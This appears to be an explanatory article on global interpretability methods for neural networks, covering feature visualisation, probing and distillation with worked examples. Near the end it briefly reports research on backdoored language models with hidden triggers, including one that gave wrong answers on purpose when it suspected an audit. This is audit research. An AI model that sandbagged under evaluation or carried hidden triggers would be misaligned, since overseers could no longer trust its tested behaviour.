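# Feature visualisation, probing and model distillation as global interpretability methods

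## What does a global explanation of a neural network try to show?

Feature visualisation, probing and model distillation are methods for describing what a trained neural network has learned. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure sets those numbers from examples, so nobody writes the rules the program follows, and a person can inspect every number without being able to say how the program tells a dog from a cat. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain such computations in terms people can understand. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) gives the usual division of the field into global interpretability, which characterises general decision patterns across inputs, and local interpretability, which explains individual predictions.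 The methods treated here are mainly global.

### A small classifier

Suppose a network sorts small colour photographs into dogs, cats and wolves. Each photograph measures 64 by 64 pixels, and each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so the network receives 12,288 numbers. These pass through several layers of units. In the standard account (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015), a unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes the result through a non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit has weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and receives inputs of 3, 1 and 4, the sum is 6 − 1 + 2 = 7, so the unit's output, called its activation, is 7. If the inputs are 0, 5 and 2, the sum is −4 and the activation is 0.

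The last layer produces one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, a larger network given a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf, produces scores of 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon and 0.4 for white wolf.

To set the weights, the training program measures how far the network's scores for a batch of labelled photographs are from the desired scores. It then computes the gradient, a list of how much the error would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats until the average error stops falling. Developers then check the network on a test set of photographs not used in training. A good test score does not show how the network gets its answers. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues,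 2022) points out that it does not imply that the learned solution is adequate either. Test photographs often share incidental features with the training photographs, so a network that relies on those features can still score well.

Image networks usually apply the same small detectors, called channels, at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's activations as a cube of numbers, with two dimensions for position in the image and the third for the channel. One channel in the network studied there responds to floppy ears wherever they appear in the photograph.

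If a late layer in the small classifier has 50 units, each photograph produces 50 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 50-dimensional space. If the layer had only two units, one could plot the photographs on paper. A direction in such a space is a weighted combination of the units. With two units and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, a photograph at (5, 0) scores 3 along the direction and a photograph at (3, 4) scores 5. A single unit is the direction that gives all the weight to that unit.

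In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) propose that the features a network has learned, meaning the properties of the input that its parts respond to, correspond to directions in the space of its units' activations. Sometimes a feature lines up with one unit. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found a unit that responds to dogs' heads seen from any angle. Another responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to several things with no obvious connection is called polysemantic, and describing this one only in terms of cats would be wrong.

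### One photograph and the general pattern

A global explanation of the small classifier would describe what it relies on to recognise dogs in general, whereas a local explanation would account for why it labelled one particular photograph "dog". Saliency maps give local explanations by highlighting the regions of the image that most influenced the score. A local explanation can also refer to the network's units. For one photograph, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates how much the floppy-ear channel contributed to the label "labrador retriever" by multiplying the channel's activation by the rate at which the label's score rises with that activation.

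An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) shows how much local and global explanations can differ. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A local explanation of that photograph attributes the label to the snow. The global explanation is that the classifier answers "wolf" whenever there is snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers based this explanation on 60 further images. One explained photograph is not enough to establish this rule, though it can suggest it. The rule is also hard to guess from outputs alone. Among people who saw ten predictions without explanations, more than a third trusted the classifier and slightly under half mentioned snow.

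*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) started with a general pattern and then tested it on individual images. It looked for the visual concepts that a classifier uses to distinguish Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. Most were parts of the dog's head, but two were grass and the tops of people's heads, which have no bearing on breed. When the researchers pasted a person into the lower right corner of sixty images, the average husky score fell from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the malamute score. With a blank patch instead of a person, it fell only to 0.342. The global explanation was useful here because it gave a prediction that could have proved wrong.

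### What each method looks for, and what access it needs

In feature visualisation, researchers choose a unit or direction and look for the inputs that activate it most. Wong (2022) writes this in the lecture notes *Explainabilty* as max<sub>x</sub> h(x), where x is the input and h(x) is the unit's activation. Researchers can search a collection of real photographs, which requires only reading the activation for each. They can also synthesise a picture by adjusting its pixels step by step. This normally requires gradients, which measure how the activation would change with each pixel.

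In probing, researchers record the activations of a whole layer for many photographs, then train a small model, the probe, to predict a property of each photograph from those activations, such as whether the ground is snowy. The network stays frozen. The simplest probe is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the layer's activations. Its weights define a direction in the layer's activation space, chosen because position along it predicts the property. Probing needs activations and labels for the property, but no gradients from the network.

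In distillation, researchers train a simpler network or other model, the student, to give the same outputs as the original network, the teacher. This requires only the teacher's outputs. If the student is simple enough to read, it can serve as a surrogate that explains the teacher. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) query a network trained on people's tastes in recipes, using sampled inputs, and fit logical rules to its answers without using its original training data. For photographs, a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would explain little, so one method in the survey by Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, fits a linear classifier to labels for human concepts.

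These needs match levels of access that already matter in AI auditing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as querying a system and observing its outputs, grey-box access as limited access to internals such as activations, and white-box access as full access, including gradients. Distillation is possible with black-box access, probing with grey-box access, and gradient-based feature visualisation with white-box access. An outsider studying a commercial model through an API, a remote service that returns only outputs, is therefore mostly limited to distillation. *UNBOX* (2026) partly gets round this restriction for image models by using feedback from a language model, instead of gradients, to search for revealing text descriptions.

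### Four claims that a result might support

Researchers often report that a network "represents" something. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, notes that the word can mean anything from being able to extract a correlated signal to being able to steer the model by editing that signal. It is safer to distinguish four claims.

The weakest claim such an explanation can make is that information is present in the network. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) say that a layer encodes a property M if the mutual information between its activations and M exceeds zero by some margin. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*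 (2026) describes how Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations and recovered the position on the board. The same kind of probe failed on a network with random weights, so the success reflected something the network had learned. Without such a comparison, finding that information is present shows little, because the raw pixels of a photograph already contain the information that there is snow in it before the network has computed anything.

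A stronger claim is that the information is simply decodable, which usually means that a weighted sum recovers it. Whether this holds depends on the kind of probe as well as on the layer. For example, one unit might output 1 when an animal appears in the left half of a photograph and 0 otherwise, and another might do the same for the right half. Together they determine whether exactly one half contains an animal, but no weighted sum with a cut-off can pick out those photographs. An empty photograph gives a sum of zero and must fall below the cut-off, so the cut-off is positive. Each weight must exceed the cut-off for an animal in just one half to be detected, but then the two weights added together also exceed it, and photographs with animals in both halves are wrongly included.

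The Othello network is a real example of this structure. Its activations represent a square more naturally as "mine" or "theirs" than as black or white. Colour depends on ownership and whose turn it is through this kind of either-or rule, so a simple probe can succeed at detecting ownership but struggle with colour.

A probe's failure to decode a property is weak evidence that the representation lacks it, because the probe may be too simple or the sample too small. Su and Zhang audited a benchmark for recognising drone intent and tried to decode how fast a drone was moving towards or away from the observer from image representations. The best correlation was 0.080, but they calculated that their data could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.599 or more, so the result does not rule out a moderate signal.

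The third claim is that the network uses the information. Su and Zhang show that a network may not use information that a probe can decode. In their small example, a layer holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and the output depends only on the sign of Z. A probe reads M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a similar finding in brains. The category of a seen object was decodable across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

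Evidence of use comes from intervening inside the network. Räuker and colleagues reason that if a unit robustly and uniquely detects dogs, removing it should make the network worse at classifying dogs. In Othello-GPT, altering the activations that coded the board shifted the predicted moves towards those legal on the altered board. The husky study instead changed the input by pasting a person into the picture. This shows that the output depends on people in the picture, but not which layer or direction carries that dependence. Hu and colleagues stress that even an internal intervention can show that a component matters without showing what operation it performs.

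The fourth claim, that a finding holds on new inputs, can apply to any of the others. The robot study distinguishes weak decodability, tested on more data of the kind the probe was trained on, from strong decodability, tested by changing the relevant factors in the input and applying the same probe without retraining. Suppose a probe for "wolf" is trained on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow. It could do very well on similar photographs by detecting the snow, then fail on photographs of wolves in a meadow. Passing the test for strong decodability would still not show that the network uses the signal.

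### Why "global" is a matter of degree

Explanations differ in how much of the model they cover and how many of its possible inputs. The search for a synthesised picture of one unit can in principle end at any image, so it covers a wide range of inputs. But the picture describes only one unit, and the network in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has tens of thousands. It also shows only what activates the unit most strongly, so a single picture of the polysemantic unit described above might show a cat and no car. A probe tests one layer for one property.

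Surveys differ on which explanations they count as global, though the label matters little as long as the scope is stated. Wan and colleagues count explanations of single units as global, alongside explanations of whole models, but place explanations of a single category in an intermediate group that they call semi-local. An account of how a classifier recognises dogs would therefore be semi-local, though it fits the broader definition of a global explanation given by Cedro and Chlebus.

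The range of inputs that a global explanation covers is harder to state, because it depends on the data used. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* presents maps of a layer's activations built from one million training photographs, and notes that they show only activations that occur in that sample. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, describes global methods that work from outputs as summaries of a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Such an average can hide a rule that applies only to some inputs, such as photographs of huskies in snow. Molnar notes that these methods become regional when applied to subsets of the data.

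Surrogates have the same limitation. Unlike a picture of a unit, a surrogate represents the whole path from input to output, but only over the region where someone has checked that it agrees with the network. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation fitted to sparse data can miss interactions between features that emerge only when one observes a substantial part of the input space. If none of the photographs used to fit a surrogate of the dog classifier shows a wolf indoors, we can only guess whether the surrogate agrees with the network on such photographs.

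## How does feature visualisation picture what a unit responds to?

Feature visualisation searches for the inputs that activate a unit most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to a 1950s neuroscience experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex. They found a cell that fired strongly for bars of light in certain positions and orientations. With an artificial network, researchers do not have to guess which images to try, because they can use gradients to change any image so that the unit's activation rises.

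Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated finding an image that a unit responds to strongly as an optimisation problem. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. Starting from random pixels, they followed the gradient to increase one hidden unit's activation. Nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a unit several layers up could have many separate peaks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the technique to image classifiers.

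Feature visualisation became widely known through DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with noise and adjusted it towards what a network classified as a banana. When they did the same for dumbbells, the pictures included muscular arms, perhaps because the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm. They also started with ordinary photographs and amplified what a chosen layer already detected, so a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) compared the existing techniques and published pictures for every channel of the classifier GoogLeNet.

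### The objective and the loop

Most versions of the method solve the same problem:

x* = argmax<sub>x</sub> [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the activation that image x produces, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The program finds x* by gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the frozen network and read the activation.
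3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation levels off or after a set number of steps.

This is training in reverse, in that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

For a unit that only computes a weighted sum, the problem can be solved by hand. If the penalty is the squared length of the input, ‖x‖², the objective is w·x − λ‖x‖². Its gradient is w − 2λx, which is zero when x* = w/(2λ). With weights w = (3, 4) and λ = 0.5, the solution is (3, 4), the same as the weights. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the loop moves to (1.5, 2), then (2.25, 3), then (2.625, 3.5), halving the remaining distance each time. Raising λ to 1 gives (1.5, 2), a fainter version of the same pattern. With no penalty, the input would grow without limit. Erhan and colleagues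 fixed the length of the input instead of penalising it, and for a first-layer unit their solution is also proportional to the weights.

Deeper units have no such formula. The current image determines which units below them are active, so the gradient changes direction as the image changes, and the loop may end on a local peak. The penalty, which affects only the strength of the pattern in the linear case, also affects what the picture shows in a deep network.

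Researchers can maximise other quantities instead of a(x), such as the activation of a channel across the whole image, the position along a direction, or the sum of a layer's squared activations, which is the DeepDream objective. For a category such as "dog", they can maximise either the raw score or the probability, which the network computes from the scores of all categories. *Feature Visualization* reports better pictures from raw scores, possibly because the easiest way to raise a category's probability is to lower the other categories' scores. But an image with a high raw score for one category may also score highly for others. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the hartebeest, an antelope, is likely to activate the unit for the impala strongly too. Raw scores are therefore better for seeing what a category's unit responds to, and probabilities for seeing what distinguishes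 the category from others.

### Why the plain method gives noise

Without a penalty, the loop usually produces an image that activates the unit strongly but shows nothing recognisable. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier labels such an image "bell pepper", but a person sees only fine-grained static.

The noise arises partly because an image has so many pixels. The small classifier of dogs, cats and wolves receives 12,288 numbers. Suppose a unit gives each of them a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every number by just 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the sum by 12,288 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 12.3, although nobody would notice the change. Many tiny, uncoordinated adjustments can raise the sum more than drawing a recognisable object would. *Feature Visualization* points to a second cause in the design of image networks. Many layers apply their detectors only at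 every second position or pool neighbouring values, which gives the gradient passing back through them a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* adds that nobody fully understands why the noise forms. It seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network give a wrong label.

The unit really does respond to this noise, which matters for security but does not help someone who wants to know what the unit detects in ordinary photographs. Researchers therefore restrict the search to more natural images, though each way of doing so has a drawback.

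**Frequency penalties** target fine detail directly. A common one is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas over static. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, which are fine detail too. Some researchers blur the gradient instead, which slows the build-up of fine detail but still lets it form if the gradient points towards it over many steps.

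**Random transformations** discourage patterns that activate the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, which disrupts such patterns. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

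With **Fourier parameterisation**, the program adjusts waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad bands of light and dark (low frequencies) to very fine stripes (high frequencies). The program scales the waves so that the broad ones change faster, and each step alters many pixels together. The best possible image stays the same, but there are many local peaks where the search can end, and the parameterisation determines which one it reaches. In practice, the pictures look better and develop faster.

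**Learned image priors** confine the search to realistic images. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a separate network called the generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture, and the program adjusts the code instead of the picture. The results look far more natural and show whole objects instead of scattered parts, but nobody can tell which details come from the network under study. If a generator had learned to draw dumbbells only with arms, for example, an arm in the picture would not be evidence about the classifier.

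**Diversity terms** address the problem that a single picture may show only one of the things that activate a unit. The program optimises several images at once and rewards differences between them. One unit in *Feature Visualization* at first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, because its picture contained eyes and downward curves. The more varied set included pictures without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a furlike texture and colour. For a polysemantic unit, the varied set shows unrelated things, such as foxes and cars, which raises the question, treated later, of whether single units are the right things to study. Diversity terms can also add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and there is no agreed measure of how different the images should be.

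These remedies are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines a penalty on large pixel values with total variation and random transformations to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted feature visualisation to Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures by removing noise in many steps. Reducing high frequencies in the gradient improved or matched the results in nearly every comparison. Starting from pure noise failed, so they had to start from an image that the model generated while they artificially boosted the feature.

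Their tests also show how much the choice of remedy can matter. For one feature, stronger transformations and an extra penalty turned a muddy texture into a clear picture of cables. Real examples matched this picture, so the change was probably an improvement. But the researchers chose their settings by eye, and a clear picture is not necessarily accurate. This is one reason to compare synthesised pictures with real examples.

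### Synthesised pictures and real examples

The older alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These dataset examples are real images, so they contain no artefacts. A researcher can also look further down the ranking to see which images activate the unit moderately or hardly at all, whereas synthesis produces only extreme examples.

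Photographs that strongly activate a unit can be hard to interpret because features occur together in real photographs. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit strongly, the unit could be responding to the bird or the branch. The nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly may also all show one kind of input when the unit responds to several. Cropping helps with the first problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features in early layers often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so it displays those patches instead of the whole photograph, which is uninformative in such cases.

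Synthesis can separate features that always appear together in the collection, because the program adds only what raises the activation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski give an example from Stable Diffusion. The photographs that activated one feature most strongly had no object or texture in common. The synthesised pictures consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the photographs turned out to share that diagonal composition. However, the synthesised pictures reached activations between 7 and 10.6, while the highest in normal operation was 3 to 4. They show what drives the feature beyond its usual range, so the photographs are still needed to connect this with ordinary use.

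The choice between searching a collection and synthesis can also depend on how many units someone wants to examine. Searching takes a lot of computation, but one pass covers thousands of units. Synthesis needs a separate run for each unit, so it takes less computation when there are only a few.

Some newer methods combine real photographs with generated images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph and changes it to activate the feature more strongly, so that a viewer can compare the versions. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shows a language model photographs with high and low activation, next to reconstructions made with the feature turned up and down, and the model must find a description that fits both. To test the description, a model given only that description and two new images picks which image activates the feature more.

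### Borrowing statistics from natural images

The Fourier method worked on the networks of 2017 but breaks down on larger ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Its synthesised pictures contained far more high-frequency energy than natural photographs, while pictures from older networks did not show this excess. The method favours low frequencies at each step, but high frequencies accumulated anyway.

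Their method, MACO, makes this accumulation impossible. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of natural photographs and lets the program adjust only the phases:

x = F<sup>−1</sup>(r · e<sup>iφ</sup>)

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F<sup>−1</sup> turns the waves back into pixels. Fine stripes can still appear, but the total amount of fine detail cannot exceed that of an average photograph. Fixing the magnitudes and adjusting only the phases is based on psychological experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. It also halves the number of quantities to adjust, removes the need to choose λ, and reduces the transformations to random crops and added noise.

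Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on classifiers other than the one they were meant to explain. When the pictures were made from a network called ResNetV2, the classifier VGG16 chose the intended category for 90% of the MACO pictures and 20% of the Fourier ones. MACO's pictures are thus more recognisable, but the researchers point out that this does not make them more accurate accounts of the network. A network may rely on a spurious pattern that natural photographs rarely contain, and MACO might be unable to draw it. Removing the crops and noise raised the target score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the pictures look less natural. The constraint can also be too tight. When *Feature Accentuation* started from a single photograph and kept that photograph's magnitudes, the results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than with the plain Fourier method.

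Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) observe that maximising an activation encourages repetition, since an image with twenty dog ears activates an ear detector more than an image with two. Their method, VITAL, instead looks for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a category, the references are random photographs of that category. For an inner unit, they are the image patches that activate it most.

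VITAL compares distributions by sorting the values. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the synthesised image, and 2, 8 and 4 in the reference image. VITAL pairs the highest with the highest and the lowest with the lowest, so the targets for the three positions are 8, 2 and 4. The squared differences are 9, 1 and 1, with a mean of about 3.7, and the program changes the image to reduce this mean. The comparison depends on how many positions have high, middling or low values, not on where those positions are. If real dogs produce strong ear activations in only a few places, a picture full of ears will match badly.

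Matching alone would also copy irrelevant background. Photographs of birds often contain grass, so a picture for a unit that detects beaks might include grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen unit, and matches the products.

VITAL's pictures are much easier to classify than those made by MACO or the Fourier method. ResNet50, classifying pictures made for its own categories, gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures, 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of the Fourier method's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the category in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. These figures should be read with care, because pictures that resemble real photographs of the category score higher, and VITAL is designed to produce that resemblance. VITAL also inherits the main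 weakness of dataset examples, which is that they can show features the classifier ignores. In the experiment with huskies and wolves, the reference photographs of wolves would all contain snow, so VITAL could well draw snow for a classifier that ignored it, unless the estimates of contribution correctly filtered it out.

### From one picture to a distribution

Every method so far trades activation against naturalness in its own way. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the trade-off in general terms. They propose that an explanation of a feature should be a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the feature's activation, or score. They look for a distribution q that has a required average score and otherwise stays as close to p as possible.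 The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over q of log(q(x)/p(x)), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

The sign ∝ means that one divides by the total so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the score counts, and a higher required average means a higher β.

Suppose there are only three types of image. Empty landscapes make up 0.90 of all images and score 0 for some feature, dogs on grass make up 0.09 and score 2, and wolves in snow make up 0.01 and score 5. With β = 1, the three weights are 0.90 × e<sup>0</sup> = 0.90, 0.09 × e<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.67 and 0.01 × e<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.48. Dividing each by their total, about 3.05, gives the shares in the fifth column of the table. The last column shows the result of keeping all images that score above a threshold instead.

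| Image type | Natural share | Score | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 1 | Share if score must exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty landscape | 0.90 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Dog on grass | 0.09 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Wolf in snow | 0.01 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

At β = 0.5 the sample is still mostly landscapes. At β = 1 about half the images are wolves, which were originally one image in a hundred. As β grows further, almost all the images are of the highest-scoring type, however rare that type was originally.

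The threshold removes the landscapes, but nine of ten remaining images are dogs that only just qualify, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the feature detects dogs. Zhou and colleagues call this boundary bias. The threshold also produces a higher KL divergence than the formula for the same average score. At an average of 2.3, the divergence is 2.30 with the threshold but only 1.22 with the formula, where β is about 0.88 and the shares are roughly 0.40, 0.23 and 0.37. Even a small increase in the threshold, from 1.9 to 2.1, would remove every dog, whereas a small change in β shifts the shares only slightly.

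The usual objective, activation minus a penalty, also fits this framework. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty acts as a crude substitute for p. In a high-dimensional space, the most probable image can be quite unlike typical ones, which helps explain why optimised pictures look like exaggerations.

Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as p to draw images from q. At each step of removing noise, their program predicts the finished image, computes how to raise the feature's activation, and adjusts the image slightly to do so. They tested 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, tuning each method to reach similar activations. Their pictures scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO's. Four human raters also found the shared concept clearer in their pictures,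 rating them 2.92 on a four-point scale and MACO's 1.92.

This brings back the problem with learned priors, because the diffusion model contributes much of what the viewer sees. The formula makes that contribution explicit but does not remove it. Zhou and colleagues accept that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that matter to how the network works. Sampling is also slower and needs more memory than optimising one picture. The framework is most useful for stating what a set of pictures represents, which a hand-chosen penalty leaves vague. Here, the set represents typical natural images reweighted by the feature.

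### Why text is harder

Feature visualisation is harder to apply to text than to images because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed gradually. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which gradient ascent can adjust freely. However, the adjusted list usually corresponds to no token, and replacing it with the nearest real one can eliminate the activation. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>56</sup> prompts of 12 tokens.

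Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on attacking chatbots, gets round this by using gradients only to suggest replacement tokens. It represents each position in the prompt as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, with 1 for the token that is there and 0 for the rest. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how much each replacement would raise the activation. GCG picks candidates from the replacements with the highest estimates, runs the model on each and keeps the one that produces the highest activation. The resulting prompts usually look like noise, mixing languages, punctuation and fragments of words.

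Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for unnatural text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization or EPO, maximises

activation − λ × cross-entropy

where cross-entropy is the language model's average surprise at each next token, so that lower values mean more predictable text. Take two invented prompts, one with an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 9, the other with 7 and 4. At λ = 0.5 the first wins by 5.5 to 5. At λ = 1 the second wins by 3 to 1. Since nobody knows in advance which λ will give the most useful prompt, EPO uses several at once:

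1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use gradients to find the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of every prompt, each with one token replaced.
4. For each λ, keep the prompt that scores best.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one, to escape from dead ends.

The resulting prompts range from fluent ones that activate the unit weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly. In one test, the goal was to find prompts that made the model Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next word without containing that word. One fairly fluent result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your". Stronger prompts began with "canine" and continued with a jumble of code and punctuation.

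A unit in Pythia also shows what synthesis can add to a search of existing text. The unit responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." EPO found that the combination "i.e. for example" activates it even more, and that it responds strongly to "exmaple", a misspelling that would be hard to find without scanning a great deal of text. However, EPO's search was unreliable here. Over 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, whereas Erhan and colleagues got steady results with small image networks. Below an activation of 5, the unit also responded to many unrelated prompts.

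### How well the text methods work

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 715 tasks for comparing such methods. In 205 of them, the aim is to activate a given sparse-autoencoder feature of a Gemma or Llama language model. In another 500, it is to change a sentence in a short story so that the model predicts a different next word. The other ten use models with a backdoor, which makes them behave abnormally when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and the aim is to find that trigger.

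They also introduced two variants of EPO. Because EPO changes one token at a time, it can get stuck where only changing several tokens together would help. EPO-Assist periodically gives GPT-4o, a general language model, its current prompts and adds GPT-4o's rewrites to the pool. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and uses another model to fill in most of the rest.

The table shows how often each method achieved a higher activation than three alternatives on the feature tasks. It includes only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing.

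| Method | Beats top dataset examples | Beats GPT-4o alone | Beats standard EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% | 60.0% |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% | – | 2.7% |

Access to the model's internals clearly helped. GPT-4o, which lacked that access, did much worse even though it saw a description of each feature and its top dataset examples. This information sometimes misled GPT-4o. For one feature, the examples suggested a response to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods obtained higher activations with famous people from the past. The two variants improved only modestly on standard EPO.

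GPT-4o did best on the stories, though it had the advantage of knowing the target word. EPO often found shortcuts. In a story about a hasty healthcare plan, the objective was to make the model predict "rash" as the next word, regardless of meaning. EPO inserted a mention of shingles and fever, so the model predicted the skin condition.

The search for triggers mostly failed. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered any password of two or three tokens. This is probably because a partly correct password does not change the model's output, so nothing guides the search towards the full password. Another model gave wrong answers on purpose when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to find prompts that triggered this behaviour when it optimised for the wrong answers directly. When Graham and colleagues instead trained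 a probe to detect the trigger inside the model and used EPO to maximise activation along the probe's direction, the resulting prompts produced the behaviour nearly every time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor would not normally have.

Whether to require fluent prompts depends on the purpose. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) compared methods by activation alone on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, and GCG beat EPO on 63% of them. In *ContextBench*, which discards garbled text, EPO beat GCG on 92%. EPO was at a disadvantage in *ADAPT*'s comparison because it worked on variants of one prompt while GCG improved six prompts independently. But adding a fluency penalty to GCG also lowered the activations, and it did not make the prompts noticeably easier for raters to interpret. The relevant pattern was usually easy to see in garbled prompts with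 very high activations.

ADAPT, their own method, begins with many short continuations to which the model assigns high probability, then alternates between replacements selected using gradients and replacements generated by the model. It beat GCG on 70% of features and EPO on 79%. The mixture helps because gradients poorly predict which single replacements will help. Candidates the gradient ranked low improved the prompt almost as often as those ranked high, although the largest improvements tended to come from high-ranked candidates. A good search therefore seems to matter more than readable text for finding out what a feature detects, though fluency matters more for learning which prompts might activate the feature in ordinary use.

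## Do the pictures help people predict how a network treats ordinary inputs?

Even a clear picture of what activates a unit most may do little to help people predict how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Researchers test this by showing people such pictures and asking them to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. They first ran these tests on a network's inner units in 2020, eleven years after Erhan and colleagues proposed the visualisation method.

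### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair activated a chosen unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and the other very weakly, and people had to pick the one with the stronger activation. Random guessing would be right half the time. In some trials, people also saw reference images from both ends of the unit's activation range. These were either pictures synthesised with the method of *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Other trials had no reference images.

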